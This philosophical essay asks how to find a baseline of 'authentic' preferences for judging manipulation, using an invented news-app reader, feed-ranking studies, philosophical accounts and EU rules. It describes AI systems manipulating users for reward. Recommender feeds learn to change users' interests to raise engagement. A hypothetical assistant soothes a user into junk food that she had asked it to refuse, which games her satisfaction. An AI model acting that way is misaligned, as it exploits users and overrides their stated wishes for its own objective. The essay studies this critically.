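# Authentic preferences as a baseline for detecting manipulation, and how to elicit them without shaping them

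## What is compared with what when we ask whether someone's preferences were tampered with?

An authentic preference is one that counts as a person's own. People use the idea when they worry about manipulation in advertising, in politics, in medicine (where a patient's consent has to be the patient's own), and lately in the design of AI systems that choose what people read or talk with them at length. Saying that someone manipulated you into wanting something often means that you would have wanted something else if they had left you alone. That claim needs a baseline, which is a set of actual or hypothetical preferences to compare with your present ones. Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference a person's own, and there is a separate debate, mostly among economists and psychologists, about how to find out what people prefer.

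Influence is any effect, good or bad, that an outside party has on what a person believes, wants or does. A good teacher and a con man both have influence. Manipulation is a wrongful kind of influence. Philosophers typically distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), but they have not settled which of the many things in between (charm, nagging, guilt trips, a flattering choice of statistics) count as manipulation.

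Some definitions of manipulation include a comparison. In *Manipulation in politics*, the philosopher Noggle (2021) describes manipulation as getting people to do something they were "not initially inclined to do", which compares their action with their earlier inclination. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, one factor in the guidelines on the European Union's AI Act is whether a technique led to a decision that the person "would not have otherwise made", which compares the decision with what the person would have decided without the technique. The two comparisons can give different results. If someone was going to change her mind anyway, her decision departs from her initial inclination, but she would have made it without the technique.

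### Ana and her feed

Ana, an invented reader, installed a news app with a personalised feed a year ago. In her first weeks, about one in ten of the articles she opened was about politics, and the rest were about cycling, food and her town. Now about six in ten are about politics, mostly national. A friend thinks the app did this to her. Ana says that she likes it this way, that there was an election, and that people are allowed to become interested in things. They agree about what she read but disagree about whether the feed manipulated her or she developed an interest.

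The feed is a recommender system, which the EU's Digital Services Act defines as any wholly or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest or rank items for its users (definition reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Such a system has no direct access to what Ana wants, so it works from what she does. According to *Compass* (2026), a paper on adjusting social media feeds, the usual signals are clicks, watch time and likes. In April 2023, Twitter based its ranking on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

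A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. In Ana's app, the policy determines which article to put on top, given everything she has opened so far. A reward function gives outcomes numerical scores, such as one point for a click and three for a share, and AI researchers often use it to represent what a person wants. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next.

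Ana's clicks train the feed, which in turn affects what she clicks. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes how this can escalate. The platform nudges a user towards some content, reading it changes the user's preference, and the changed preference leads to more of the same behaviour. Ana opens three articles about a scandal, and the app shows her five more. Now that she knows the people involved, the next article interests her more than it would have before she read the others. None of this is sinister so far, since people come to like opera in much the same way.

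### Chosen, stated, and held on reflection

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Such a ranking can show in what a person chooses (revealed preference), what they say (stated preference), or what they still prefer after thinking it over. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, leaving out the mental part. Most economists have not adopted his proposal. Under his definition, the fact that Ana opens political articles would be enough to establish that she prefers them.

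Ana's behavior, her stated preference and her view on reflection all differ. She opens the angriest posts. In the app's survey, she ticks "satisfied with my feed". On a weekend without her phone, she thinks that she does want to follow politics, but that the quarrels tire her and tell her little.

Real readers show similar gaps. For 806 Twitter users in February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They shuffled these together and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users rated the algorithm's selection 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Both differences are small, but Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform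 with the ranked feed. So, at least for political content, the feed that kept people on the platform longer was not the one they said they preferred.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they would like in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources, but had not engaged with those sources any more than with poor ones. The final sample was only 20 people, and the researchers deliberately excluded those who showed no gap, so the study is better evidence of what the gap looks like than of how common it is. A larger audit of news recommenders, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), found that people could often name their main interest but missed much of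 the rest. For 77% of 698 users, the category they read most was among the interests they had listed, compared with 55 to 62% expected by chance. But the overlap between their listed interests and the main categories they read averaged only 0.23, where 1 means the two sets are identical.

People's choices also conflict with each other. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users of X professed with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their professed values moderately well (average rank correlation 0.30), while posts that the algorithm pushed up ran slightly against those values (−0.15). The posts people liked or reposted fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, possibly because people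 reply to what annoys them. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. What Ana "chooses" therefore depends on whether we count the accounts she follows or the posts she replies to.

We can't assume that what Ana says she wants is more authentic than what she clicks on. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, anger went down, but the drop in partisan content came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. People also give survey answers that sound good, and they take only seconds to answer. Kim and colleagues treat stated preferences as a proxy for what people would choose after careful consideration. That may be fair for a task with ten coins and some thought, but Ana's tick in the survey is not the same as her thoughts on that weekend.

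### Four meanings of "what she really wants"

The friend's complaint is that the feed has led Ana away from what she really wants. That phrase has at least four meanings, and the answers can differ. Suppose that the facts about Ana are these:

- What she wanted before: one political article in ten.
- What she would want now if she had never had the feed: three in ten, because there was an election and her colleagues talked of little else.
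- What she would endorse on reflection: six in ten, as now, but with reporting in place of the quarrels.
- What she would want if fully informed: two in ten, nearly all about the town's housing plan, which will decide her rent and which the feed has never shown her.

Compared with what Ana read before she used the feed, half of the articles she opens have changed. Compared with what she would have read in the same year without the feed, only three in ten have changed, because the election accounts for the other two. On reflection, she objects to the tone but not the amount. If she were better informed, she would also object to an omission that neither she nor her friend had noticed.

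A person's earlier preferences are the easiest baseline to establish and probably the worst. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people change without being manipulated, often for the better, as when a news recommender keeps its user informed. A test that treated any change from the baseline as damage would also treat the effects of schooling as damage.

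Comparing with a year without the feed fixes that problem. This comparison relies on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that anyone claiming influence has to say what it is relative to. Their baseline is how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, which researchers can quantify if they have a model of how people change. They add that this natural course need not be a good one. For example, without the feed, Ana might have picked up her politics from a loud uncle.

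Nobody can observe that other year, and switching the feed off now does not recreate it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, with 4,965 completing the study. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithm later described the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people who already had it produced no comparable shift in the other direction. This seems to be partly because users kept following the activist accounts the algorithm had led them to. So if Ana deletes the app for a month and keeps reading about politics, that is weak evidence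 that the interest was hers all along. The experiment also measures only an average effect across groups. Most of the 25.2% would presumably have held that view anyway, and the data don't identify those who would not.

Reflection is attractive because it leaves the verdict to Ana, but her verdict may depend on whether we ask her before or after her preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more reliably than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of how she got there, though it would have horrified her when she made the request. Ana's "I like it this way" could be the same sort of approval, or she could simply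 have found a new interest, and her words would be identical in either case.

A baseline of what Ana would want with full information might avoid her present blind spots. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), suggests that the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed may come closer to their "authentic preferences". But someone has to correct the preferences people actually show, and Gabriel notes that the method is then no longer strictly empirical. Ana has never asked for articles on the housing plan, so anyone who says she really wants them is relying on a theory about her.

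### Building the baseline and learning it

Settling the argument between Ana and her friend therefore requires building the baseline, which means deciding which of these comparisons matters and saying what the baseline would contain. It also requires learning the preferences that go into the baseline without altering them. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person prefers, whether by asking, watching choices or interviewing.

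Asking people about their preferences can spoil the baseline because the asking can change what they prefer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on decades of decision research to argue that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, and their preferences vary with whether a researcher has them choose, rate or price the options. Asking directly about influence is risky too. If a researcher asks Ana whether the feed has made her more political, she may lean towards yes simply because people tend to agree with what an interviewer puts to them. Carroll and colleagues raise this worry in the 2023 paper.

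A system that learns continuously can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) observes that recommenders often do this, and that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. If Ana's app tests her interest in politics by showing her political content, a year of testing may create that interest. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's own objectives become the user's wishes after long interaction.

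How much asking Ana distorts her preferences depends on the baseline. For her earlier preferences, the app's logs from her first week can be used without asking her anything, but they record only clicks, and the feed was already influencing those. For the year without the feed, comparable people who don't have the app are better evidence than Ana's own answers, because she has no special knowledge of a life she did not lead. Her reflective view is harder to elicit without influencing it. She may not have one until someone asks her to reflect, and then the questions, their order and the interviewer's facial expressions all shape it. To learn what a fully informed Ana would want, someone has to either guess or inform her, which means choosing which facts to present first.

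## Does detecting manipulation require a baseline?

The argument for a baseline is that influence makes a difference, and a difference has to be measured against something. Ana's satisfaction with her feed doesn't show whether it manipulated her, since she could sincerely approve of the result either way. A patient may also feel manipulated by a doctor who only passed on bad news. If people can both miss manipulation and report it where there was none, it seems natural to compare Ana's preferences with the ones she would otherwise have had.

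Some philosophers define manipulation partly by comparison with a baseline. Robert Goodin's 1980 test, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has two conditions: the interference is deceptive, and it is contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it. Gregory Whitfield (2020) defines manipulation as an intentional attempt to make people want or do something other than what the influencer takes their will to be, by methods that obscure the influencer's intentions and make them deniable. Goodin's baseline is the target's presumed will, while Whitfield's is the influencer's belief about that will. Both definitions also include a condition on the means, so a departure from the baseline is not enough to count as manipulation.

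The argument shows only that measuring how much the feed changed Ana requires a baseline. Detecting manipulation may not require one, because what makes an influence manipulative may be how the influencer went about it. If Ana's satisfaction is poor evidence, there is other evidence to consider besides how she would have lived without the feed. Someone who finds the letters in which a swindler planned his lies can see that he set out to deceive, without knowing what the victim would otherwise have done with the money.

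### Judging how the influence works

On some accounts, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The standard example is a subliminal message that makes people buy Coke without thinking about it, though real subliminal messages probably don't work that way. Taken literally, this definition excludes most of what people call manipulation, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it a good deal. But if the definition is broadened to cover any influence that isn't rational, it includes dressing up for a job interview. To avoid both problems, Massimo Renzo (2025), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that manipulators use their targets' reasoning, so that the targets either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

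In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decision-making, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The key condition is that the influence is hidden. This condition clearly separates manipulation from both persuasion and coercion, since people generally know when someone is giving them an argument or threatening them.

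But plenty of manipulation seems to happen openly. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who is about to turn thirty and has no plans for children. When she starts seeing adverts for baby products, she knows why and understands how the targeting works, but she still begins to doubt her plans. Some readers will find the adverts merely annoying. Klenk's second example, taken from Anne Barnhill, is harder to dismiss. A father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, even though she may know exactly what he is doing.

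*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Ideally, people hold true beliefs and attend to the relevant ones. Their desires match what they believe they have most reason to do, and their emotions fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. A person acts manipulatively by trying to move one of another person's levers away from its ideal setting. Iago does this to Othello by arousing a jealousy that the facts don't warrant. Hansel does it to Gretel without telling her anything false. They both know it is her turn to choose the restaurant, but he sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than she should.

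The ideal setting is a norm, so applying it doesn't require predicting how jealous Othello would have been without Iago. Even if he would have been a jealous husband anyway, Iago acts manipulatively by trying to make him more jealous than he has grounds to be. Noggle adds that, since few people have ideal beliefs and feelings to begin with, manipulation pushes them further from the ideal than they already are. The target's present state therefore matters as a starting point, but it doesn't set the standard.

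Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the influencer's own view of the ideal. He models this on lying, since you lie when you assert what you believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true. An advantage is that influencers can tell whether they are breaking a rule against manipulation. A drawback is that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this and replies that racism is a different vice, which may be worse. Others, such as Jason Hanna, would ask whether the resulting belief or feeling is in fact faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it.

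Nagging is hard to explain as trickery, because a teenager can nag without misleading anyone. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who takes a drug he isn't convinced he needs because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Most who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way. In 2025 Noggle tried to bring pressure and trickery together by arguing that both work through mistakes. Under pressure, the mistake is to act against one's better judgement. Others, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover everything people call manipulation.

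Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it will reveal to that person any reasons for doing so. Parents who trick a toddler into wearing a coat can care very much about the reasons for wearing one and still be careless in this sense. (Klenk suspects that this is often permissible, so he uses "manipulation" more neutrally than people do when they complain of it.) The account includes a counterfactual about whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to his target. It doesn't depend on what the target would have done without the influence.

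### Three sales in a bicycle shop

Suppose that Ana goes to buy a bicycle. The baseline is what she would have bought if the salesman had only taken her money.

- **A pitch that fails.** She wants a steel touring bike. The salesman, borrowing a line from a car dealer in Klenk's paper, tells her to imagine what her colleagues would think if they saw her on the carbon one. She sees what he is up to and buys the steel bike.
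- **Honest advice.** He tells her, truthfully, that the steel frame is a size too big and will hurt her back. She buys a different bike.
- **Flattery for a sure sale.** She has come in determined to buy the carbon bike and would have bought it from a vending machine. He tells her that she has the build of a racer, which he doesn't believe. She is delighted, and buys it.

Here is whether each sale involves manipulation on four accounts, the first of which simply equates manipulation with a departure from the baseline.

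| Account | Pitch that fails | Honest advice | Flattery for a sure sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden influence, as in Susser and colleagues | No, because she notices | No | Yes, if she doesn't notice |
| Away from the ideal settings, as in Noggle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Careless influence, as in Klenk | Yes | No | Yes |

Of the three, only the honest advice changes what Ana buys, and it is the only one that nobody would call manipulative. A departure from the baseline is therefore not sufficient for manipulation. A defender of baselines could answer that we should instead compare Ana's purchase with what she would have bought if she had known about frame sizes, so that the advice moves her towards the baseline. This works, but the new baseline no longer predicts what she would have done without the salesman. It is a standard for what she ought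 to know, which makes it much more like Noggle's ideal settings.

Advice can appeal to emotion without being manipulative. In one of Noggle's examples, someone describes starving children in vivid detail to make a listener sad enough to give the children's suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. Noggle calls this a kind of counselling. The same description would be manipulative if the speaker thought the suffering was irrelevant and wanted to distract the listener from something else.

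People say both "he tried to manipulate me" and "he didn't manage it" about the failed pitch. Susser and colleagues, as Klenk quotes them, speak of successful manipulation only when the target is unaware of it. Klenk objects that what the salesman has done then depends on how alert Ana is. If she sees through him by luck, his pitch no longer counts as manipulation. Klenk also fears that governments would conclude that they should train the public to be more watchful and leave the manipulators alone. The dispute is partly about words, because a person can act manipulatively without anyone being manipulated, and Klenk's definition covers only the acting. For Ana to have been manipulated, the pitch must have had some effect on her, and that effect can be compared with a baseline.

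The flattery is the most awkward case for a baseline, because Ana buys the same bike on the same day at the same price. One reply is that the baseline should include her reasons as well as her purchase. If she would have bought the bike for its gears and now buys it because she feels like a racer, her reason has changed, and Renzo's point about acting for the wrong reason applies. But suppose she enjoyed the compliment and bought the bike for its gears anyway. Her decision matches the baseline, yet the salesman still flattered her with something he knew was false. On Goodin's test, he did not manipulate her, because the sale was not contrary to her will. On Whitfield's definition, it depends on what he believed. He was trying to change her will if he thought she was wavering, but not if he knew her mind was made up.

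So manipulation can occur without any departure from a baseline. We still need the baseline to say what the manipulation did. Suppose that the steel bike costs €900 and the carbon one €3,000. If Ana wanted the steel one and the salesman's patter got her to buy the carbon one, it cost her an extra €2,100. If she wanted the carbon one all along, it cost her nothing, although he behaved no better. (The sum gets harder if her colleagues were also working on her at the time.)

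### When the influencer is an AI system

Most of the accounts above depend on the manipulator's intentions. We can at least guess at a salesman's intentions, but a feed may have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour. It could end up with tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. We could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and conclude that the algorithm doesn't manipulate, or say that it manipulates only in a looser sense. We could also attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

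Carroll and colleagues (2023) look at four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. In the diagram for Ana's feed, one path runs from the choice of article to her interests and then to her later clicks. Because that path passes through her interests, the feed can get more reward by changing them. The incentive alone doesn't show that the feed does so, since training may not have led it to that strategy. An incentive isn't strictly necessary either, because an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance, though this is very unlikely. Still, Carroll and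 colleagues expect much of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice to come from training incentives. A system that optimises over a longer period has more opportunities to manipulate, because effects such as addiction to a feed take more than one step to develop.

They use "intent" to mean that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. One definition they discuss, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, requires that the system performed the action, that it could have done something else, and that no alternative had higher expected utility under the system's own model of the world. This is hard to apply to a language model because researchers can't read its model of the world directly. But without an intent requirement, a harmful action that a system took once while trying actions at random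 could count as manipulation.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, because someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Zaire's case is a problem for this view because she knows about the adverts and never agreed to them, but nobody is coercing her. It is also unclear what people must be unaware of. Ana knows that her app has a feed, but not how its developers trained it or why it chose today's top article.

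Researchers can study incentives, intent and covertness without knowing what Ana would otherwise have wanted, but they need a baseline to study harm. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition from Richens and colleagues on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The alternative to a feed could be one that shows the newest articles first, a random one, a competitor's, or no platform at all, and whether the feed is harmful may depend on which is chosen. Even after choosing, someone has to judge which changes are bad, and people will disagree about that when the changes are political.

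Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues point out that, under this definition, even a system that puts maths exercises in order to help pupils learn would be manipulative.

### Tests in current rules

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act combines a test of the process with a baseline. The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025 and requires a case-by-case assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must thereby cause them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", in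 a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

If an AI system were selling the bicycles, its honest advice would be lawful under this article, because advice is not one of the listed techniques. The flattery would also fall outside the ban, since Ana would have made the same decision without it. The failed pitch is less clear. The word "objective" suggests that an attempt could be enough, but the article also requires a decision caused by the distortion, and Ana made no such decision. None of the three would be likely to do significant harm anyway. The alternative term, "effect", matters more for a feed like Ana's because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, it allows the ban to apply even when nobody intended to manipulate.

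The reasons for the ban have more to do with the process. In its non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission bases the ban on autonomy and human dignity, and objects to AI systems that reduce people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". This is close to the view of philosophers such as Claudia Mills, who object that manipulators treat reasons as tools for influencing people. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

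EU consumer law uses a similar counterfactual but applies it to the average consumer rather than the actual customer. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Distortion means impairing consumers' ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A court can therefore rule against the bicycle shop without finding out what Ana would have bought, and even if she saw through the pitch, because a likely distortion is enough.

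This test is harder to apply when sellers tailor their messages. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who argues that reasonable-person tests no longer fit advertising aimed at one person at a particular time of day. A company that does this may also produce so many versions of an advert that it can't recover the one Ana saw.

The guidance on manipulation in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, mostly concerns the means of influence. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This resembles Noggle's ideal settings, since an appeal to fear is acceptable when there is something to be afraid of. The constitution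 adds that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

Rules about means also cover well-intentioned influence. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that systems that steer people towards healthier behaviour or better learning may still use manipulative means. A chatbot that makes Ana feel guilty until she goes for a run would break such a rule even if the run did her good.

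A reviewer can apply most of these rules to a transcript without guessing what the user would otherwise have believed. But Anthropic's standard for dependence does use a baseline, because whether reliance on Claude is acceptable depends partly on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. A transcript may not show this.

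## What makes a preference a person's own?

The best-known philosophical account of what makes a preference someone's own also starts from endorsement on reflection. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, observes that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette (a first-order desire) and also want to be rid of that desire (a second-order desire). A second-order desire is one kind of meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change.

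Frankfurt focuses mainly on second-order volitions, in which a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. The doctor's wish to feel the craving is not a second-order volition, because the doctor does not want to act on it.

Frankfurt then compares three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first hates his craving and always struggles against it, without success. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the second desire to win, so he can meaningfully say that the force making him take the drug isn't his own. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same conflict but doesn't care which desire wins. The third, the willing addict, is delighted with his condition and would try to bring the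 craving back if it faded. He couldn't stop even if he wanted to, but he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

On this account, Ana's urge to open the angriest posts isn't fully hers, because she rejected it during her weekend without the phone. Her interest in politics is hers, because she wants to follow it.

On this account, a preference can also be someone's own even if another person put it there. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that somebody deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He thinks both may be fully responsible for the addict taking the drug, much as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for the light going on. By the same reasoning, the fast-food habit that Alice's AI assistant steered her into could be her own, since she approves of it.

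Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why the higher desire should have any authority over the lower one. The smoker's wish to be rid of her craving is still only a desire, and she might not care whether it prevails. Appealing to a third-order desire doesn't settle the matter, because that only adds one more desire to the conflict. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question to ask. Watson calls this reply arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to consider any higher-order desires.

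Watson proposes distinguishing wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends she would say make for a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Watson thinks people usually ask first what is worth doing, or in Ana's case what is worth reading, and only then, if at all, which of their desires they should act on.

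Her answer could still mislead. Watson notes that a strong desire can colour people's judgement while it lasts, so Ana may think the quarrels are important while she is having one. Moral language is also an unreliable sign of a person's values. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may still feel guilty at the thought of it after she stops believing there is any reason to stay married. Watson would not count that aversion among her values.

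### Beth's new values

Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts are both structural: they look at how a person's attitudes fit together at a given time. Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* describes a case that challenges all such accounts. Cyr's *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* presents Matt King's version of it. Ann (a different person from Ana) is an exceptionally industrious philosopher. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but enjoys other things more, and works only as much as she must. Their dean wants Beth to work more. He has a team of psychologists work out which hierarchy of values makes Ann so industrious, and neuroscientists then implant it in Beth and erase every value that competes with it. Beth is now as devoted to her job as Ann is and, on critical reflection, supports her way of life just as fully.

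Ann and Beth now have the same relevant attitudes, so on a structural account, if Ann's devotion is her own, Beth's is too. Yet most people who hear the story think that the dean caused Beth's devotion and that something has gone wrong. Examining Beth more closely won't reveal the problem, because her second-order volitions match her desires and she values what she does. Requiring her attitudes to be coherent doesn't help either. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, objects that brainwashers could condition someone so severely that she lives as they intended for the rest of her life, and her whole life would then be coherent.

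A structural test could still detect less thorough manipulation. If the team had implanted only an urge to work and left Beth's old values in place, the urge would have conflicted with those values, and she would have questioned why she was working on a Sunday.

Frankfurt accepts the consequence. He holds that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire and it fits well with the rest of his mind, then as far as his responsibility is concerned, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, calls this a hard-line reply because it rejects a verdict that most people find obvious, but he thinks it is defensible. He also points out that most adults can't drop their values at will. He couldn't, for example, stop caring about his wife's welfare this afternoon if he tried.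 If that is right, Beth's inability to shake off her new values doesn't set her apart from Ann.

*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert, 2009) defends the hard line using another of Mele's versions of the case, in which the manipulation turns Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, it is reasonable to blame her, because blame responds to the ill will that people show us, and her ill will is real.

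This is a good argument about blame, the subject of much of this literature, but a weaker one about baselines. We can blame the new Beth for what she does and still say that her present wishes are no guide to what she would have wanted if the dean had left her alone.

A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Mele's 2019 book, *Manipulated Agents*, suggests that Frankfurt could also reply that a manipulated person doesn't really identify with her new desires. But then it would matter how she acquired them, and Frankfurt has said that it doesn't.

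### Would she have resisted?

Historical accounts say that it does matter. Christman asks about the process by which a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire:

- She did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
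- Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman intends "minimally rational" to be an undemanding standard. He requires that a person's beliefs contain no manifest contradictions and that her desires be transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

Beth's devotion to work fails Christman's test because she would presumably have resisted the neuroscientists. Ann's probably passes. During her year with the feed, Ana might not have minded if she had noticed that reading about the election was making her more interested in politics, but she might well have objected if she had noticed that opening one furious post brought her five more. Her interest in politics could therefore be her own even though her taste for the quarrels isn't.

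It is hard to decide whose resistance counts. The new Beth has Ann's values and might thank the dean. She can reflect as well as Ann can, so it isn't obvious that Christman's second condition excludes her gratitude. We seem to need the old Beth's view of the procedure to get the intended answer. Robert Young had proposed a similar test of whether a person still identifies with a desire after learning how she acquired it. Christman objects that strong enough conditioning could make her identify with the desire even then. In his later work, which Quante (2012) assesses in *Autonomous by default*, Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how it arose. His objection to Young also applies to this test if the conditioning has removed her capacity to mind.

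Mele avoids the difficulty by looking at the values the manipulators replaced. In the 2025 paper, he argues that a person is not responsible for an action if (1) for years, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, (2) he was responsible for having those values, (3) recent manipulation, to which he didn't consent, suddenly and radically changed them, and (4) nothing remains of his old values that could lead him to act otherwise. His central example is an exceptionally nice person who worked hard to become that way and wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer.

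Ana's year was almost nothing like this. Her preferences changed slowly, through thousands of her own clicks, and much of her old outlook survived. The feed may still have removed her responsibility for those changes, though, because Mele claims only that the four conditions are enough to remove responsibility, not that they are necessary.

### Everyone's first values came from others

Historical accounts have trouble with ordinary upbringing. As Christman says, nobody is self-made. We all got our first values from parents, teachers and neighbours before we could judge those values, and we later used them to judge everything else. An account that rules out every preference other people instilled in us would therefore leave us with none of our own.

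Asking whether the child would have resisted gives odd results. Many four-year-olds strongly resist brushing their teeth, but we don't conclude that an adult's wish for clean teeth isn't her own. We could instead ask what the child would have accepted if she could have reflected rationally. But then we have to decide which values she would have used, and the obvious candidates are the ones her parents later gave her.

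Mele answers that a person only needs to lack a certain kind of bad history; she doesn't need a good one. His example is Athena, who comes into existence fully formed, with beliefs and values. If such a being is possible, Mele thinks she might be responsible for the first thing she does, even though she has no history. An ordinary child could then start out with values that she did nothing to earn.

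But this leaves open why a parent's influence is acceptable and the dean's is not. In a later article that Mele quotes, McKenna suggests that it is "just dumb luck" which values small children start with, and that only the content of those values matters, not their origin. Mele disagrees. He imagines Mickey, a very nice little boy to whom manipulators give a rascal's values overnight. The next morning, Mickey gleefully does something unkind. Blaming him seems unfair, even though he wasn't responsible for his nice values either. Mele thinks this is because Mickey had already learned a little from the consequences of his actions and adjusted his behaviour, so he had played a modest part in forming the values he lost.

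This explanation works less well for someone who never had other values to lose. McKenna quotes Robert Kane's discussion of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community whose founder has had its members conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have. The members are thoroughly satisfied with themselves. Their conditioning was gradual and didn't replace any earlier values.

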